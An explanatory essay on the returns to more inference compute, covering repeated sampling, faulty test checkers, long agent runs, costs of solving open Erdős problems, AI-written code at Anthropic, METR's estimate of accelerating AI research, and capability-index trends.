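If each attempt has a probability p = 1 percent of solving a problem, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once. At p = 0.01 percent, 100 attempts have only a 1 percent chance, and reaching 63 percent takes 10,000. For any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, because each one multiplies it by 1 − p.

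A benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, so its average behaves differently. The table shows an imaginary benchmark with equal numbers of problems at four levels of difficulty.

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
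| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

After the first row, each tenfold increase in attempts adds between 16 and 25 percentage points. With each increase, the model solves the remaining problems at one level of difficulty and begins to solve those at the next, which take ten times as many attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when such a mixture produces a power law. What matters is how many problems have a success rate close to zero. If the density of problems near p = 0 is approximately C · p^(b−1), then for large k

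−log(average pass@k) ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

Γ is the gamma function, whose value here is constant once b is fixed. When almost every problem has been solved, the left-hand side nearly equals the share still unsolved. In the simplest case, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1). It falls to 10 percent after 9 attempts, 1 percent after 99 and 0.1 percent after 999. With more very hard problems, b might be 0.5, and each tenfold cut in the unsolved share would take 100 times as many attempts.

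Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against Pythia's attempts at 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average failure rate across problems followed a power law. They also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires this kind of tail of very hard problems.

The hardest problems therefore determine the returns to a large budget, and their success rates are also the hardest to measure. A model that fails a problem 10,000 times might solve it once in 100,000 attempts, once in a billion, or never. Brown and colleagues note that a model which gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem with unlimited attempts, but this doesn't help when attempts are limited.

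### Choosing among the attempts

A high pass@k score is useful only if there is a way to recognise the right attempt. A program can do this for software and formal proofs, but for most questions the user needs one answer and has no key to check it against.

When Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. They then tried to pick an answer without the answer key, by majority vote, by taking the attempt that a separate model scored highest, and by combining the two. With a hundred times as much text, the method that improved most raised accuracy only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

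The gains from majority voting level off because more votes only confirm the model's most common answer, as in training by majority vote. If the model gives the right answer to a question 1 percent of the time and a particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, 10,000 attempts will contain about 100 right answers and 3,000 copies of the wrong one.

To check whether the rare right answers were lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind 105 right answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems and found it valid in 96. Most of the reasoning was sound even on problems that the model solved at most 10 percent of the time. A better judge could therefore have recognised many of these right answers by their reasoning.

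### Tests that accept wrong programs

In programming, a computer can choose among attempts by running tests, but tests can pass incorrect programs and fail correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program. Of the 122 competitive programming problems they examined, 35 had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

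A test that rejects right programs usually just makes the search longer. A test that accepts wrong ones is worse, because the search stops at the first program that passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this puts a ceiling on accuracy which no budget can raise. If each attempt has a probability p of being right and f of being wrong but passing anyway, and right programs always pass, then with unlimited attempts

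accuracy = p/(p + f)

Suppose f is 2 percent. If the model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, the first program to pass will be right 83 percent of the time. If the model solves the problem only 1 percent of the time, that falls to 33 percent. Making more attempts raises the chance that at least one program passes, but it doesn't make the first program to pass more likely to be right.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by drawing at least 200 attempts per problem from each model. They accepted programs that passed the original tests and then graded them with a much more thorough set. One accepted program was supposed to pick the positive numbers from a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

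Weaker models produced more of these false successes. For several of them, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let these models catch up. The false successes also tended to be less readable and to break style instructions.

The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong program does. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the four models in one comparison did best with five attempts or fewer, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. At that ratio, submitting a program in the example above is worthwhile only if it is more than 80 percent likely to be right. Only the easier problem meets that threshold. If the two kinds of problem are equally common, then after 20 attempts without a pass the odds are about seven to one that the problem is the harder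 kind, so it is better to give up.

The best number of attempts is not always low. The Code Llama models could make many more attempts than Llama 3.1 70B before false successes outweighed the benefit, at least when the penalty for errors was low, and the researchers could not explain why. The experiments also covered only short programs and tests written by people. The formula applies to any checker that accepts wrong answers, but not to a proof checker, which practically never does.

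### Reasoning for longer

Independent attempts don't reuse earlier work, so a model that goes wrong at step 40 of its first attempt starts the second at step 1. With longer reasoning, it can keep the first 39 steps and redo step 40.

The advantage can be very large if the model detects its mistakes. In the earlier fifty-step example, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes about once in 70,000 attempts. If it could detect each wrong step and redo it until it was right, it would finish in 63 steps on average. Brown and colleagues also expected better results from giving a model its earlier attempts and any feedback on them, which their experiment did not do.

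Real gains from longer reasoning are much smaller and roughly logarithmic: each doubling of the computation adds about the same number of points. In the OpenAI chart that Ord analysed, o1's AIME score rose by about 9 points per doubling. If the shortest answers took 1,000 tokens, the first 9-point gain would require another 1,000 tokens, and the sixth, from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, would require another 32,000.

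In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) report that performance generally improves predictably over a wide range of computation, then shows diminishing returns. They also show that the benefit of a larger computing budget depends on the measure. On any fixed test, no score can exceed 100 percent, so a user whose budget grows slowly will eventually almost match one whose budget grows quickly. But a user who wants to cut errors from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then to 1 in 10,000, may keep benefiting from the larger budget.

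More reasoning can also make an answer worse, for example when a model revises its work without outside feedback. Suppose each review corrects 20 percent of a model's wrong answers and spoils 10 percent of its right ones. If the model starts at 50 percent accuracy, the first review raises it to 55 percent. If it starts at 80 percent, the first review lowers it to 76 percent. After many reviews, both end up at about 67 percent, where each review spoils as many answers as it corrects. A model that is usually right gains from further review only if it spoils very few right answers, so longer reasoning depends on the model's judgement just as repeated attempts depend on a checker.

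### Twelve hours on one task

Many engineering tasks give feedback along the way. For example, a programmer can test whether a change makes a program faster. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how ten model versions used additional time on 71 such tasks, which included speeding up code for graphics chips, developing machine-learning models and writing formal proofs. On EdgeBench, one of the study's two benchmarks, the models worked for up to 12 hours. At each checkpoint the researchers recorded the best verified score so far, so the recorded score could never fall.

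They fitted a curve in which every doubling of the time multiplies the odds of the score by a constant. If q is the score as a fraction of the maximum, t the time and t₀ the time of the first checkpoint, then

q/(1 − q) = e^A · (t/t₀)^κ

The parameter A sets the early score, and κ sets how quickly the score rises. Both depend on the model and the kind of task. Two models can have similar early scores but different values of κ. On formal mathematics, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had about the same early scores, which then diverged.

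The average score rose from 38.3 points about a third of the way through to 44.9 at the end, and it was still rising in the last interval. But the share of models that improved on a typical task fell from 83 percent in the first interval to 48 percent in the last.

Part of that decline comes from how the researchers divided the time. The first EdgeBench interval, from 2 to 4 hours, doubled the time spent, while the last, from 10 to 12 hours, added only a fifth. With purely logarithmic returns, the last interval would produce about a quarter of the first interval's gain even if the models had not begun to run out of ideas.

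Stalled runs waste time, so Zheng and colleagues designed a rule that predicts the gain from continuing a run and stops it when that gain is too small to justify going on. In a test on records of finished runs, the rule saved about a third of the time and lost 2.4 percent of the final score on one benchmark and 3.3 percent on the other. Stopping every run at the same point to save 30 percent of the time would have lost about 10 percent on the first benchmark and 5 percent on the second. Most of the rule's benefit on the first benchmark therefore came from recognising which runs had stalled. Outsiders can't yet reproduce that result because the team has not released its records of individual runs.

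### Sixty-eight open problems

No one knows in advance how hard an unsolved mathematical problem will be, but a computer checking a formal proof almost never makes a mistake. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected them from 652 that remained open, choosing only problems for which a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

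Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved nothing. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. It also solved a third, Erdős's problem 1, but that took $405, and the evaluators did not count it. The model could overspend because they had metered it at about half its eventual price.

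Epoch AI, which built the benchmark with Bloom, then gave GPT-6 Astra many more attempts, often with larger budgets.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

The model's 3 percent score is therefore not its chance of solving any given problem. If it had a 3 percent chance on each attempt at the 56 others, it would fail all 172 attempts at any one of them only about once in 200 times. Some problems were well within the model's reach, a few were barely within it, and most were so hard that these attempts can't show whether it would ever solve them.

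### What a solution costs

Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, since each attempt costs $300 and 3 percent succeeded. They suggest this may be modest for an important open problem. However, Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on attempts that solved five problems in total, or at least $44,000 per solved problem. If that total includes the roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, the three problems solved after that run cost about $67,000 each. As on SWE-bench Lite, later solutions cost more than earlier ones, though the comparison is rough because the budgets and the software around the model varied.

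The 14 successful attempts in the table cost less than $4,600 together, about 2 percent of the total, and the rest of the money went on failures. Announcements that give only the cost of successes are therefore hard to interpret. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* reports that the tokens for all ten cost an estimated $2,000. But eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company also tried other major problems without success and has not disclosed how many or what they cost. If Epoch AI counted only the cheapest successful attempt at each of its five problems, its bill would be less than $1,600.

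The cost per solution is thus an average over problems already tried. A mathematician can't use it to estimate the cost of solving a particular one of the remaining problems, which the model may be unable to solve at any realistic price. Prices for a given level of ability also fall quickly, so a search that is too expensive this year may be affordable later.

Having to write proofs in Lean probably makes the model look weaker than it is. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model resolved. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

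### Keeping what a search finds

Once a search has found a proof, mathematicians can reuse it with almost no extra work. But if GPT-6 Astra were given problem 571 again without the proof, it would have to repeat the search, and it might fail, as it did in two of its three attempts.

The gain lasts only if somebody saves the solution or trains a model on it, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1-Zero on checked attempts. A long search can find solutions to train on that a single attempt would almost never produce, but the 172 failures on the Erdős problems yielded no proofs for training.

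The checker matters even more when the solutions become training data, because a wrong program that passes its tests then counts as a good example. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weak models with unreliable tests can't produce data good enough to train a competitive reasoning model, though they did not test this.

Published solutions can also reach later models through ordinary pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the benchmark, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. A later model trained on those proofs might reproduce them in one attempt, using little compute. Epoch AI can leave such problems out when it compares models, since a correct proof would no longer show that the model could have found it on its own.

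## Models that write the code for their successors

A model's output can improve a later model without becoming training text. Suppose a model rewrites part of the software that trains language models, and the new version runs 20 percent faster on the same chips. The developer can then put 20 percent more computation into the next model in the same time. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the extra computation removes about 3 percent of the next model's loss above E.

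A developer can usually test whether one such program works, but measuring how much thousands of them speed up the development of new models is much harder. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published many figures on this from its own records, and an outside group published an estimate in November 2026.

### Who writes Anthropic's code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code is code that has been accepted into the shared code a company's systems run on. The figure counts only merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes lines that other software generated. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but they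 also count scripts and experimental code.

Counting lines gives a thousand-line routine test a thousand times the weight of a one-line fix that saves a training run. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800, with up to 160 of them not credited to Claude. Since 160 lines would be more than the engineer's entire earlier output, many of them probably came from Claude or other software too.

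A later Anthropic study found that commits per engineer (saved sets of code changes) had risen about fivefold in six months. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, the study also cautions that more code isn't necessarily better code.

Staff surveys are another way to measure the effect. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a research organisation, had little confidence in an earlier survey of this kind. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, it criticised the small sample and the framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

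### When Claude "leads" the work

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure that covers research as well as code. It rates each kind of work on a scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large portions of a task under close human direction, and AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", as AI doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

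For example, a researcher might ask Claude to find out why a new model does badly on long documents and to fix the problem. This is AL4 if Claude plans and does most of the work, and AL3 if the researcher chooses each experiment and Claude writes the code. At AL5, Claude would notice the problem, fix it and deploy the fix by itself.

By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's own models assigned the ratings, based on internal records such as Slack messages. The result also depends on how the company divides research into tasks and weights them. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks, modelled on the O\*NET database of occupations, partly to make different companies' figures easier to compare.

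OpenAI instead describes its progress by the size of the tasks its systems can do. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is also the company's own assessment. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. The two companies' claims are hard to compare, because a system that can handle a three-day task might do 5 percent of a laboratory's work or half of it.

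### Good experiments and poor results

Claude performs best when someone else sets the goal and a program can measure success. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model, without breaking the code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not imply that a real training run would go 52 times faster.

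A more open-ended experiment tested whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that the strong model closed, where the gap ran from the weak supervisor's performance to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 percent, reaching 65 percent would mean recovering a quarter of the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which it would have to do before it could improve the next Claude.

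Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to try next. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step, then had various models propose their own from the same point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's proposal better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' proposals were judged better only about 20 percent of the time.

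Outside researchers have tested whether agents can train a model from start to finish. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark that gives an agent one chip and ten hours to raise a small base model's score on a target test. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken.

| Who did the later stages of training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 |
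| GPT-5.4 with ordinary programming tools | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with human engineers' procedures written out for it | 26.9 |
| The models' own developers | 51.1 |

With the written procedures, the agent achieved about 45 percent of the improvement that the developers had. The developers very likely had far more computing power and time, but they were building models for general use, while the agent had to prepare for only one test at a time. Most of its attempts failed. In one set of runs, Yu and colleagues counted 111 times that the agent trained a model and then tested it, but only seven lasting improvements.

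In two case studies, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave unpublished research questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that in ordinary software development, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. At those rates, each release would take more than twice as much coding activity as before.

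Part of the explanation is that people can't keep up. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and that staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that, according to a later study by the company, its agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. If each agent worked twice as fast but waited just as long, a session would be only 10 percent shorter.

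### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview about 15 members of staff. METR wanted to know how fast the company's models were improving, which is a much better test of the feedback from one model to the next than the amount of code. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's main conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

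The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The trend includes models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi notes that with only the public models, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

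The estimate depends on METR's choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were a third higher than in those years, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.4.

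METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that about 80 percent of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. If so, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate instead of about 1.9 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long.

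Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR discloses in the published version of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

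Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told the company that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, The Indian Express reports. These estimates came from informal polls and may be far too high, but even if they were right, the overall pace might only have doubled. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and had no effect on the rest, all of the work together would take about half as long.

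Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress, and the company's position on whether this has happened has shifted quickly. In its August risk report, Anthropic did not believe that its models had reached the threshold. In the system card published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times but no sustained doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

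*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the latest change. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible, but the second is partly a forecast, so it adds little to the evidence that AI has already doubled the pace.

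### When progress speeds itself up

A better model can speed up research on the next one, which can then speed up research on the one after that. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how fast research gets harder. Let s be the factor by which each improvement in AI raises research output, and d the factor by which the next improvement takes more work than the last. Then

time for the next improvement = time for the last one × d/s

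Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, each improvement makes the work s times faster, and each new improvement takes d times as much work as the last. If s is 1.5 and d is 1.2, the next three improvements take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, so progress accelerates. The formula would fit any number of improvements into the first five years, which is impossible in practice because experiments take time and chips are limited. If s is 1.2 and d is 1.5, the next three take 15, 18.8 and 23.4 months, so progress slows down. AI is still useful here, because the second improvement would take 18 months without it instead of 15.

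These examples leave out help from elsewhere. A company that hires more people and buys more chips can keep up its pace even if s is smaller than d, so steady progress doesn't show that AI is driving its own improvement.

The value of s can also change. Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose AI does 80 percent of research work and people do the rest at their old speed. Suppose also that each improvement doubles the speed of the AI's part and is 1.3 times as hard as the one before.

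| Speed of the AI's part | Speed of research as a whole | Work for the next improvement | Months it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| 32 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 10 |

Progress accelerates at first and then slows down, although the AI's part doubles in speed every time. The 20 percent of the work done by humans comes to take up most of the time, so research can never run at more than five times its original speed. A company in the second or third row would see its models improving faster than ever, but could not tell from that alone whether the acceleration would last. Similarly, METR's estimate of a doubled pace is evidence that AI now speeds up research a good deal, but it doesn't show that research will keep accelerating, as a self-sustaining process would have to.

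METR looked for significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data and computing power, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Its view changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in the result. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) estimated in September that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but were getting stronger. The writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical that month because he saw no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wrote in September that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, "is starting to happen across the industry".

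Much of this disagreement is about whether AI can take over the work people still do, especially choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. In the table, if AI's share of the work had risen from 80 to 95 percent by the fifth row, research would run about nine times as fast as at the start and the next improvement would take less than four months. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. It says research judgement may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, but concedes that more compute and data might not be able to produce it. McCandlish says METR has concluded that AI currently can't make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

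## The record since 2023 and what it implies for long-run growth

Under the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Yet since 2024 the best models have gained a roughly constant number of points a year on a broad capability index, and the length of the tasks they can complete has grown exponentially. The two patterns are compatible because developers have multiplied the inputs to training every year and because small reductions in error make much longer tasks possible. Developers can't keep multiplying the inputs forever, so any forecast of long-run growth must include an assumption about what happens when they stop.

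### About 14 points a year

For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each benchmark as well as a capability for each model. It assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−k(capability − difficulty)))

The constant k sets how steep the curve is. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a k of 0.1, a model at 150 on the index would score 50 percent, and models at 160, 170 and 180 would score 73, 88 and 95 percent. Each 10-point rise in the index adds less to the benchmark score than the one before. Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 165 does not mean a model is 10 percent more capable than GPT-5.

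The scores below come from Epoch AI, except the last, which is from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
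| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | |

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which started the trend in April 2024, put the rate at about 15. Models that don't reason at length gained only 6 points a year. The average from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra is between 11 and 12 points a year, lower than the rate since September 2024 because the highest score hardly rose in the year after GPT-4.

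Scores also shift slightly between editions of the index. One edition lists GPT-4 at 125.8 and another lists GPT-6 Astra at 167, while ProPakistani gives Claude Fable 5 as 161. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, puts the current record at 174, which would be 8 points above GPT-6 Astra. If the record belongs to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the gain took eleven weeks. The trend would have added 3 points in that time. But the 90 percent intervals around the record scores from February to June 2026 are 5 to 6 points wide, so it is too early to call the extra 5 points an acceleration. Globaia also starts its count from a GPT-4 score of 122, which matches Epoch AI's figure for the June 2023 version of the model, so its total rise of 52 points shouldn't be compared with a series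 that starts at 126.

Progress has also been uneven across fields, which a single number doesn't show. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead at 167. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the institute's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

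### Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

METR measures capability by a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of the measurement, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and re-estimated 14 models. The new estimates were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the recent values by up to 20 percent. Later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

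Because the growth is exponential, researchers describe it by its doubling time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tests for faster progress using the logarithm of the horizon, so that every doubling counts as an equal step. But the doubling time depends on which years are included, and the differences add up quickly. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to about 167 hours, a month of full-time work.

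| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, 2026 | about 4 months | 8 times | 14 months |
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 months |

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January release, estimates a rate of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. This estimate falls between the first two.

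METR can't yet tell which line the newest models are on. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. A model that completes such tasks half the time has a 38 percent chance of completing at most one or at least four of the five. The estimate for a strong model therefore depends heavily on luck and on the shape of the curve fitted to shorter tasks. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". Writing and timing tasks that last for weeks takes a lot of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says METR may also skip some releases for lack of capacity.

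Companies have reported demonstrations that run far longer than the tasks METR has. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 copies of itself or other agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system. This shows that such a project can succeed, but a time horizon is based on a success rate, which can't be estimated from one project that Anthropic chose itself.

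### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5 to 98 percent

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5 percent of the original 50 problems, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). The model later solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated.

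The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Some early answers may have been right but marked wrong under the old answer key. This can explain only a little of the rise, however. If 42 percent of the original 50 problems had been impossible to get marked right, a score of 5 percent would have meant solving about 9 percent of the sound ones.

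Over roughly the same period, the ECI record rose by only 16 points. The leap on Tier 4 is consistent with steady progress if its problems are about equally hard, because a model then goes from solving almost none of them to almost all within a narrow range of the index. For the same reason, a score of 98 percent is little evidence of how well the model would do on harder mathematics. In its first run on the 68 open Erdős problems, a pre-release version of the same model solved two within the budget.

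### Fifteen times the effective compute

A formula with diminishing returns can produce steady gains on an index. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the loss above E falls with compute as

L − E = K/C^0.178

log(L − E) = log K − 0.178 · log C

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore removes the same share of it, about a third. Fogelson and colleagues cite a study that built a capability index with the ECI's statistical method and found that the index rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Developers who multiply their compute by the same factor every year should then gain about the same number of points each year.

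They have done so. The compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and better methods have reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. As an illustration, assume that compute grows 5 times a year, that efficiency grows 3 times and that the index gains 15 points. Effective compute, which is the product of the two, grows 15-fold, so

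15 / log₁₀ 15 ≈ 13 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute

13 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 6 points a year if compute stops growing

The second result falls to 4.5 points a year if efficiency growth is 2 instead of 3, and rises to about 8 if it is 6.

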